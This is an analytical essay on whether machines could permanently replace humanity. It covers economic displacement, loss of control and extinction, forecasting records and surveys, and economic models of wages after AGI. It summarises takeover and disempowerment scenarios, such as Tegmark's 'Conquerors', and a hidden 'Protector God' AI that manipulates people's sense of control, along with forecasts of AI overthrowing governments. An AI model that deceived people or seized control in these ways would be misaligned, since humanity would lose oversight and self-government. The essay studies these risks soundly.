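# Would machines replace humanity for good? Forecasts of economic displacement, loss of control and extinction, and what would count as evidence

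## What does it mean to say that machines have replaced humanity?

The claim that machines will replace humanity is a long-run forecast about technology, and people have made versions of it since the nineteenth century. It conflates three different events. Machines could take over the work that people now do for pay, they could take over the decisions that steer civilisation, or humans could go extinct, whether or not machines outlasted them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) objects that mass death, state collapse, extinction and the loss of human control are grouped together in public debate, although a population can experience one of these without the others.

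### Macrostrategy and losses that last

Macrostrategy is the study of how present choices affect the very long-run future of civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered it, according to EA Forum's *Macrostrategy*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It became a core subject of the Future of Humanity Institute, the now-closed Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. The field is small and has no settled name. Probably only dozens of researchers devote themselves to the field's questions about artificial intelligence (AI), according to 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from a careers-advice non-profit.

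In his talk *Macrostrategy*, Bostrom (2016) started from someone who wants to maximise the expected value of an action's long-term consequences and who gives people equal weight whenever they live. For such a person, how long a loss lasts can matter far more than how severe it is. Suppose civilisation has a million years ahead of it. If humans lose control of it for a century and then regain it, they are without control for one ten-thousandth of that time. If they lose control in the same year and never regain it, they are without control for nearly all of that time, but the first hundred years could look exactly the same in both cases.

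The calculation depends on the million-year figure and on giving every generation equal weight. It will seem weaker to readers who discount distant generations or doubt that anyone can foresee effects so far off. 80,000 Hours also concedes that macrostrategists theorise about AI systems that do not exist yet, with little precedent to check their theories against. A simpler reason to care about permanence, which requires no view of the far future, is that people can correct a mistake only while the means of correcting it survive.

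The field's central term is *existential catastrophe*, the permanent destruction or drastic reduction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, explains the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could mean a world without humans, a collapse beyond recovery, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. *Lock-in* is the point after which an important feature of the long-run future has far fewer possible outcomes than before. Because an existential catastrophe must be permanent, a worldwide collapse from which the survivors rebuild is only a global catastrophe in the vocabulary of the EA Forum.

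Bostrom has also sorted humanity's possible futures into four groups, according to EA Forum's *Long-term future*: early extinction, a plateau at some highest level of technology, recurrent collapse, and advance into a "posthuman" condition that people today would hardly recognise. The groups are not defined by who does the work or who makes the decisions, so a plateau under human government and one under machine government belong to the same group. Discussing replacement therefore requires looking at who fills those roles.

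### Three roles that machines could fill

*Replacement* means that machines come to fill a role that humans filled, and the word has no definite meaning until someone names the role.

*Economic displacement* means that machines do what people used to do for pay, whoever owns the machines and whoever governs. The technology that could complete it is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI able to do all the economically valuable work that humans do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with AGI and separates what AGI makes feasible from what firms would choose to do. A machine able to do a task may need so much computing power that hiring a human is still cheaper, so the arrival of AGI would not by itself end all human work. Economists measure the human contribution to production by the *labour share*, the part of national income that pays for human work. In the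 United States it has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Restrepo also tests more directly whether the economy needs people, by asking what would happen if half of them stopped working. Today's economy would collapse, while the AGI economy in the model would carry on without them.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on loss of control seldom establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome is still open and to achieve them reliably. Many of those writers mean only that operators can no longer constrain a particular AI system. A company could lose control of a system in that sense and shut it down the next day, without any change in humanity's hold on its food supply and laws. As a claim about humanity,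 *loss of control* means that humanity as a whole can no longer shape civilisation's course, even if individuals live well. *Disempowerment* is the condition of the humans who live on afterwards. It is relative if they stay well off and absolute if they cannot secure basic needs. *Delegation* is much milder, since people hand a decision to a machine but keep a working means of taking it back.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales calls humanity's loss of influence over civilisation "disenfranchisement" and distinguishes it from two other things powerful machines could do to people. Domination is the illegitimate power to make people act as they otherwise would not. Incapacitation undermines their ability to find food and shelter, form social ties and build a good life. A population could escape both and still have no say in where civilisation goes. Under Bales's definition, humanity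 would not be disenfranchised if a single human dictator set civilisation's course, however little influence everyone else had.

Humans are the population that carries civilisation on, and a *successor*, meaning a non-human or altered-human population, could take their place. *Extinction* means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. On some views, extinction need not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the replacement of our species need not be a catastrophe if its successors share the properties that give humans their special moral importance.

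### Six possible states

We can classify outcomes by whether the economy needs human work, whether humanity controls its own course, and whether any humans are alive. These three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, but three are impossible because an extinct humanity can neither work nor control its course. That leaves five, and dividing extinction by whether machines carry on civilisation makes six.

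| State | Needed for work | In control | Alive | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed and in control (today) | Yes | Yes | Yes | People do most of the work, and human institutions set the course. |
| In control but not needed | No | Yes | Yes | Machines produce nearly everything, and humans can still change what the machines do. |
| Needed but not in control | Yes | No | Yes | The economy runs on human effort, but humanity can no longer choose its direction. |
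| Alive, neither needed nor in control | No | No | Yes | People survive, perhaps in comfort, on terms they cannot set. |
| Extinct, with machine successors | No | No | No | No human remains, and machines carry civilisation on. |
| Extinct, without successors | No | No | No | No human remains, and nothing carries civilisation on. |

Even the top row rests on evidence. The labour share supports the claim that the economy still needs people. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 concluded that AI systems could not yet create loss-of-control scenarios, and that there was too little evidence to tell when or how they might become able to. AI has advanced quickly since then, so this conclusion may already be out of date.

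The other rows have only imagined cases. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In "Enslaved God", humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce enormous wealth, so they have control without being needed. People live under an AI's rule in both "Zookeeper" and "Benevolent Dictator", but the people in the zoo lament their fate while most of the dictator's subjects approve. Machines outlive humanity in "Conquerors", where they get rid of it, and in "Descendants", where humans accept a graceful exit and see the machines as worthy children. In "Self-destruction", humans kill themselves off before anyone builds a superintelligence, so they go extinct without being replaced.

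The scenario nearest to "needed but not in control" is "Gatekeeper", in which a superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from creating another. Its helper robots are slightly less intelligent than humans, so people presumably still have work to do, and they run most of their own affairs. But one goal, creating another superintelligence, is permanently out of their reach. Chin and colleagues would ask at what level humanity controls its course in that world, because people can lose control over one kind of goal and keep it over others. The table's yes-or-no entries don't show these degrees of control.

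### Why one replacement does not entail another

Restrepo's model shows how far displacement could go with humans still in charge. Once machines can do all the essential work, a worker is worth at most the computing power needed to do the same job. That value has a ceiling, while the economy's total computing power keeps growing, so the labour share falls towards zero, although wages do not. If human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources, total wages even end up above their level before AGI. The rest of the income goes to the owners of the computers, who could be human under the model. Restrepo's suggested remedies, a universal income or public ownership of computing power, assume a society that can still legislate for itself.

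Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such a society would last. In their account, governments and markets serve people in large part because they depend on people's labour. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, and the firms that gained from automation would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. If this causal argument is right, people could be in control without being needed, but that condition would be unstable.

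The dispute is over whether human influence depends on people being useful or on laws and property that could outlast their usefulness. Retired people still vote and own assets, but they are limited evidence for the second view because they live in countries that depend on other people's work. Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has ever seen a society without that dependence.

It is easier to picture people losing control while keeping their jobs. Bales mentions a world that AI has made so complex that humans struggle to understand it or shape what happens, and people in that world could still have jobs. This has happened on a smaller scale. Plantation economies, for example, depended on enslaved people, who had no say in how those economies were run. Workers whom an economy needs do have leverage because they can strike, but to use it they must be able to organise and know what to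 ask for.

Humans could also lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues hold that enough disruption by AI could cause this, for instance by breaking the processes through which people notice what is happening and respond. Neither humans nor machines would then be in control, so it would be wrong to call the result machine rule. Evidence that humans have lost control therefore does not by itself show that machines have gained it.

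Loss of control does not amount to extinction either. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for large, healthy populations that remain permanently disempowered. Bales sees a causal link between the two, because people who care whether humanity survives now make many decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard. The strength of this link depends on what the machines do with their power. Only the inference from extinction to loss of control and economic displacement comes close to holding by logic alone, since people who do not exist can neither govern nor work.

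### Permanence as a separate claim

A replacement is *permanent* if no means realistically available, at the time or later, could reverse it. Each row of the table describes a single moment, so it cannot show that a replacement is permanent.

The conditions for permanent replacement differ from role to role. An economy that had stopped needing people could come to need them again, for example if governments restricted the machines. That might become harder over time, because Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills they think machines will take over, even before the machines are ready. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence together with the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. Extinction is very nearly permanent by nature, though successors that kept human genomes and had the means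 to raise children might in principle bring the species back.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither a long wait nor a slim chance of recovery shows that a loss is permanent. A society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will, and a low estimate of its chances describes the estimator's uncertainty about an outcome that is still open. Greaves reaches a similar point from the definition of catastrophe. Suppose a totalitarian regime uses AI to take over the world and looks almost certain to last. An observer soon afterwards may naturally call this an existential catastrophe, but cannot be certain that it is one, because the regime may turn out to be short-lived.

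Economic data, the absence of a disaster and people's own reports could all mislead an observer trying to tell whether machines had permanently replaced humanity. A collapse in the labour share would not be enough evidence, since it would also occur in a world where humans owned and governed the machines. The absence of a catastrophe would not show that humans were still in control, because they could lose control gradually through many reasonable acts of delegation. People might also wrongly believe they were in control. In Tegmark's "Protector God" scenario, an all-powerful AI intervenes only in ways that preserve the human feeling of control, and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. A survey in that world would find people confident that they ran their own affairs.

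## What have forecasters predicted, and how well have they done?

Nobody has yet observed machines permanently replacing humanity, so much of the evidence on whether they would consists of forecasts. The best-known forecasts estimate when machines could do what people do. Forecasters usually make separate guesses about what would follow for jobs, government or survival, often without dates.

### Machines that do the work

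Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they were still far from this. He had already announced in a 1957 talk that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", according to a review of early AI predictions by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2016). The foundation thinks one likely cause of this optimism was that the first AI researchers expected to find out within a few years how humans think.

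Simon's forecast about employment was more cautious and has aged better. In a 1960 essay, he imagined the company of 1985. He expected people to keep an advantage in flexible problem-solving, in using their senses and hands adaptably, and in walking over rough ground to wherever a job needed doing. The economist Langlois, in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), judged that these predictions had held up remarkably well. They rest on the principle of comparative advantage. Employers give each person or machine the tasks at which it is relatively better, so a person can be worth hiring even beside a machine that is better at everything. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, Simon concluded in 1965 that people and machines could both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity.

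In the same year, Simon predicted both that machines would be able to do all human work and that people would still have jobs. Only the first forecast had a deadline, and it failed. The second has held so far, though whether it would hold after AGI is an economic question. Langlois reached his verdict more than twenty years ago, when he expected machines to remain narrow specialists because specialists make economic sense. General-purpose language models have considerably weakened that expectation.

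Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecast on the falling price of computing. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he predicted that a personal computer would have the processing power of a human brain in about forty years. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who admires Moravec, puts the forecast at roughly ten trillion operations a second for $1,000 by the 2030s and calls it remarkably accurate. Readers still disagree about whether the book predicted human-level machines by that date or only the hardware for them.

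In 1999 Moravec gave different dates for human-level machine intelligence in different places. The abstract of *Robot* forecasts that machines will reach human level by 2040 and pass it by 2050. In the article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that robot brains would only start to rival human intelligence by 2050, on computers ten times as fast as the 1988 figure. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) reported the forecast as one about work, with humanity retiring as early as 2050 while robots do everything. But Moravec also expected human dominance to end, and welcomed this, regarding the robots as our evolutionary heirs. None of these dates has arrived.

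### Machines that rule

Some older forecasts concern control. *Darwin Among the Machines*, Samuel Butler's 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, argued that people were creating their own successors by improving machines a little every day. "In the course of ages" humans would become the inferior race, and machines would treat them as humans treat horses and dogs. Butler expected humans to survive and probably to live better than before, because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. His forecast belongs in the "needed but not in control" row of the table of possible states, at least until machines can reproduce without help, which he thought very remote.

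Butler named no year, so his prediction can never be proved wrong. His letter does offer a crude test of whether machine rule would be permanent. He urged people to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. This test doesn't distinguish depending on something from losing control of it. People could not give up farming either, but they still decide how to farm.

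A century later, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far surpassing any human at every intellectual activity could also design a better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. The better machine could do the same again, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

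Good's description of the machine was much more accurate than his date for it. He expected a very large artificial neural network that worked in parallel, handled language well and learned partly by reward and punishment, which is a fair outline of today's leading systems. He was far less definite about the consequences. He said the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought the human race might become redundant, but also that its survival depended on building the machine early. He gave a date only for the machine's arrival, and that forecast is hard to score by itself. He called it "more probable than not", and someone who means 55 per cent by that expects to be wrong nearly half the time.

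Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, came closest to forecasting a permanent loss of control. In his 1997 book *March of the Machines*, he argued that machines would become more intelligent than people, that commerce and arms races would push people to give them autonomy, and that a takeover was almost inevitable. According to the book's blurb, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years and be more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty. No robot could do what a cat does in 2002, though nobody had said how to measure a cat's brain power. The deadline for the second forecast is 2047.

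### Surveys of researchers

Simon and Good's predictions were too early, but their colleagues were more cautious. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that in 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. Most of them expected anything like human-level machine intelligence to take at least fifty years, which meant 2022 or later.

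In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues how soon AI would reach dozens of milestones. The survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was the largest of its kind at the time.

Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50 per cent. They did this for two milestones that sound almost identical. The first is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, which they call full automation of labour, is when machines can do the same for every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey in the series, had already found a wide gap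 between the two dates, and later surveys found it again.

| Year of survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues admit that they do not know why they are not. They suggest several possibilities. Before the occupations question, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go, and thinking through real cases may have made them more cautious. They may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" and desk work when they read "task". Some may have answered about when firms would adopt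 the machines, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible. (The commonest suggestions for the last jobs to go were in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own line of work.)

The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a given chance of being reached, and the other half estimated the chance that it would be reached within a given number of years. For the every-task milestone, the first group's answers gave an even chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. The 2047 date combines both groups' answers, and Grace and colleagues do not know which form gives more accurate answers. Only 15 per cent of the people they contacted took part.

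Both milestones concern what machines could do. People could still be working after machines reach them, for the cost reasons Restrepo gives, so 2047 and 2116 are not forecasts of when machines will take our jobs.

Part of any change between surveys could also come from who happened to reply, because each survey questions a new sample. The every-task date moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months before autumn 2023, after moving one year in the previous six years, but Grace and colleagues found little sign that widening their pool had affected the results. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, has since set up a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that surveys the same experts repeatedly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), this may help researchers tell real changes of mind from noise and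 see which experts respond best to new evidence.

### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because the question combines two outcomes, we can't tell whether a respondent who answered 5 per cent was thinking of a world without people or one in which billions of people live on with no say in anything.

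Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, assigned at random. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question was about future AI advances causing such an outcome, and 10 per cent when it was about human *inability to control* future advanced AI causing it. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so the second event cannot be more probable than the first. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group results are. Naming a mechanism probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. The third version added a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5 per cent, so respondents either thought nearly all the danger fell within a century or paid little attention to the limit.

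The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked a more precisely defined question. It ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and brought together experts on nuclear weapons, biology and AI with "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. The organisers, from the Forecasting Research Institute, published the main results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

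| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

In the last two rows, the experts are about thirty AI specialists, and their median for extinction is eight times the superforecasters'. The participants argued in teams, with cash prizes for accuracy, and Astral Codex Ten reports that neither side changed its forecasts. The superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a short time, and no one has tested them over eighty years.

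These figures and the 5 per cent from Grace and colleagues cover different outcomes, so the common comparison between them is misleading. If eight billion people lived permanently under machine rule, that would count towards the 5 per cent but not in the tournament. If 3,000 people survived a war, that would count as an extinction in the tournament, although the species would still be alive and might recover.

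In April and May 2023, the Institute ran a follow-up in which eleven AI sceptics and eleven people worried about AI tried to work out why they disagreed. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* uses a broader definition of existential catastrophe than the Institute had used before, counting a large enough fall in population or very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction. The scale on which people answer also affects their estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a finding by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

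In a November 2026 debate that Shapira published as *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcaster Prakash Narayanan put the chance of "doom" by 2050 at "literally zero" but gave a 5 per cent chance that every human body will have been discarded for silicon by then. If no living member of *Homo sapiens* remained, that would be extinction with successors. Narayanan evidently does not count it as doom, and some philosophers would agree, but a poll that asked only about doom would have missed his 5 per cent forecast.

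### Individual forecasts in late 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, announced a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028 on a blog in late 2011, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in 2023. Legg was still "comfortable" with 50 per cent in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls*. The forecast is for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI falls well short of doing all economically valuable work because it does not include manual labour.

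In December 2025, Legg's fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he thought it was two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Hassabis has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and economists take the technology seriously. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes his public statements partly advocacy.

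Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, until recently thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He expects most of the speed to come from the step in between, when automated research compresses years of progress into one, as in Good's intelligence explosion. But he does not think current systems are ready to take over office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, he calls the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs totally wrong, because such models still lack basic abilities to learn.

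Patel then hosted a debate between two forecasters, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November. Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, a decade after Patel's 2030, but Erdil's date includes manual work and Patel's covers only expertise. For 2027, Erdil predicted AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which anyone will soon be able to check. If he is right that such robots are still a year away, Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any work a man can do remains false more than forty years after its deadline.

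In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of revised forecasts from 18 November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who compare dates are often talking about different milestones, such as a system that can fully automate AI research and one that can do all digital work. Mowshowitz, who follows the field closely, is one of the few to put a date on losing control for good. He thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass the point of no return during 2027.

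The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano goes further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano also sees a 50 per cent chance that pressing ahead as fast as possible ends disastrously. He offered both forecasts while calling for a pause. Because they depend on what people do, they will not have failed if governments or companies slow down and nothing terrible happens.

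### Why an extinction forecast cannot pay

Forecasters usually improve because someone scores them. A common method, the Brier score, penalizes them by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters can expect the best score by reporting the probability they believe.

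A forecaster who believes extinction has probability p and reports q can be penalised only if it doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody is left to impose the penalty. The expected penalty is then (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who thinks extinction 10 per cent likely and someone who thinks it 90 per cent likely would both do best to report no risk at all, even though the same scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of the weather.

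Waiting until 2100 would not do much to settle the disagreement either. The superforecasters' median probability that humanity avoids extinction from AI by then was 99.62 per cent, and the AI experts' was 97 per cent. Survival would therefore shift the odds between the two views by less than 3 per cent.

Markets have the same problem. The economist Tyler Cowen asks people who predict doom why they do not short the market, meaning sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back cheaply after a fall. Shapira discusses the challenge in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* and partly agrees with Cowen about interest rates. The point has some merit, since people who expected no future would save less and borrow more, and lenders would notice. But a short sale pays off only if prices fall while there is still time to spend the money. If AI first made companies extremely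 profitable and then killed everyone, the short-seller would lose money until the end.

A bet on extinction can work if the sceptic pays first. For example, the sceptic could pay $100 now, and the pessimist could return $150 in ten years if everyone is still alive. But $100 at 4 per cent interest would grow to about $148 by then, so someone who needed a loan might take the bet without believing in extinction. A larger repayment would make the bet less attractive as a loan, but it would also give the sceptic more reason to doubt that the pessimist will pay.

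Another way round the problem is to pay forecasters for predicting what a separate panel of careful people will say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The organisers can score these forecasts within weeks. But the method rewards agreement with informed opinion, so if the whole panel shares a mistake, forecasters earn money by predicting it.

Bets on loss of control would be hard to settle for different reasons than bets on extinction. People would still be alive to pay, but they might not know they had lost control, or might no longer run the institutions that settle bets. A bet that the loss would be permanent would also have no date on which it could be settled.

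## If machines can do all the work, what becomes of humans in the economy?

Forecasts of human-level machines usually stop at the date when machines could do every job. Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI starts at about that point and continues into the long run. Economists disagree mostly about what would happen to wages, and most of that disagreement comes from a few assumptions.

### How Restrepo's model works

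Restrepo treats the economy as a list of tasks. Each task has a computing requirement, the number of operations per second a machine needs to match one person. With AGI this number is finite for every task, though it may be enormous. The model covers physical work by counting the energy and machinery that robots use as part of their computing power, or *compute*. It also covers work that seems to need a human, because Restrepo supposes that enough compute could make up for whatever a machine therapist lacks. Restrepo also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

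Some tasks are *bottlenecks*, meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more and more of them. Likely examples are producing food and energy, science and national defence. Other work is *supplementary*, meaning output can grow for ever while the amount of this work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics as examples.

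Machines eventually do every bottleneck task. Suppose people kept one such task, repairing power lines, and machines did the rest. The number of people is limited, so the number of repairs would stay about the same while everything that depends on them grew. The price of a repair would rise until it became profitable to use machines, however much compute each repair took. The price of supplementary work never rises that way, so firms may leave some of it to people permanently.

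In an ordinary factory, extra machines make each worker more valuable because somebody has to run them. Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, a worker contributes only the compute that their work frees for other uses. If an AI system can teach 20 lessons or draft 100 contracts in a day, and a person can do two of either, then a day of the person's teaching saves a tenth of the system's day and a day of drafting saves a fiftieth, so the person is more useful teaching. At a rent of $50 a day for the system, the person's day is worth $5. Competition would keep the wage there, because an employer would use the machine rather than pay more, and a rival would hire away a worker who was paid less.

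Adding up all workers in this way gives the economy's total output:

output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the total compute, A is the output that one unit of compute yields, and H is the compute it would take to replace every worker at the task where replacing them costs most. The formula is exact if every task is a bottleneck. Supplementary work adds another term, but its value stays below the cost of automating it, because otherwise firms would automate it. A worker whose replacement would take h units of compute earns A × h. That wage is positive because compute has other uses, and it levels off because in the long run neither A nor h grows. (In an extension where AGI also does science, better technology raises the value of compute and labour alike, so wages keep rising.)

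Labour's share of output can be at most H / (Q + H), where Q is the world's computing power and H is the computing power needed to replace human labour, so the share tends to zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ and could one day reach 10⁵⁴. If replacing a person takes as many operations as a brain performs, H for 8 billion people is 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second on the lower estimate.

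| Total compute (operations per second) | Ceiling on labour share, brain at 10¹⁶ | Ceiling on labour share, brain at 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | about 100% | about 100% |
| 10²⁷ | 7% | 89% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 10⁵⁴ | effectively zero | effectively zero |

The top row doesn't apply to today's economy. The ceiling applies only when compute does all the bottleneck work, and 10²¹ operations a second, equivalent to 100,000 brains, is far too little for that. That figure dates from 2023, so the total is already higher. On the lower brain estimate, the ceiling reaches 50 per cent when compute has grown 80,000-fold from its 2023 level. The world's compute grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace an 80,000-fold rise would take 44 years. Another 27 years would bring the ceiling down to 0.1 per cent. If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, these dates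 move by only 18 years.

The weaker assumption is that compute keeps growing. Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that people build more machines only while the return covers what savers require for waiting to spend their money, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year, plus the value lost when new chips make old ones obsolete. Faster progress increases that loss. If returns fell below this level, the stock of machines would stop growing and capital's share of income might settle at 60 or 80 per cent, with labour keeping the rest.

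In *Discussion* (2025), a published response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian raise a similar doubt about the chips themselves. The performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can substitute for hardware, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But algorithms have theoretical limits too, and Thompson and colleagues think the economy could settle into a state where compute stays limited. People would then keep a share of income because building enough machines would never become worthwhile.

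A shrinking labour share does not by itself make workers poorer. If output rises from $100 to $1,000 while labour's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent, total wages rise from $60 to $100. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that wages can also rise as labour's share falls in a competitive economy without AGI. It estimates that further automation would raise average wages, though it could lower them in some sectors.

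### Would wages cover the cost of living?

Restrepo's result that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI rests on a thought experiment in which some workers withdraw to a zone without AGI and work as people did before. If compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, they would produce as much as they used to. But a competitive economy already arranges its workers in the most productive way, so moving them cannot raise output. They must therefore already earn at least their old wages.

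The weakness of this argument is that its proof compares complete automation with no automation, starting from an economy that has no compute at all. Workers today are somewhere in between. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would benefit from the move from partial to full automation, and cite evidence that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. People who withdrew from the AGI economy would also need tools, and whoever owned the tools might earn more by using them to build robots.

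*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how far wages could fall. In its economy, production requires every one of many tasks, and machines master them in order of complexity. While human labour is scarce, people do only what machines cannot do and earn a premium for it. The premium disappears when the automated fraction of tasks passes k / (1 + k), where k is capital per unit of labour. If k is 10, the threshold is about 91 per cent. Beyond it, too few human-only tasks remain to occupy everyone, so some people work at tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. In one example, wages rise steeply until machines do about four-fifths of the tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85 per cent, even though machines still cannot do about a tenth of the tasks.

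After the drop, wages in this model are back at their level before any automation, which is also the floor in Restrepo's argument, so the two models are compatible. Restrepo is right that wages have a floor if nothing else is scarce, but that floor could be far below modern wages.

Saving can delay or prevent the drop in wages. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the growth of capital, which makes labour scarce again by giving workers new machines to use. With the values they chose, wages rise for ever if machines take over less than about 18 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and collapse if automation is faster. In their simulation, a single burst of automation that leaves some tasks permanently out of machines' reach makes wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year. If machines can do every task, no rate of saving prevents the collapse.

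The economist Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, disputes how low wages would end up. A modeller has to choose what to hold fixed in the equations as machines become perfect substitutes for people, and a different choice from Korinek and Suh's could put wages at almost any level. Trammell says that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for theirs. The 85 per cent drop therefore illustrates how suddenly wages might fall, but is poor evidence of their final level.

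Trammell also shows that wages can fall towards zero even when nothing is in fixed supply and people and machines still help each other a little. This can happen if robots that work alone improve much faster than the tools people use, because investors then move their money from tools to robots until hardly any worker has equipment. If the two kinds of technology improve at the same speed, wages rise.

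### Land, energy and the long run

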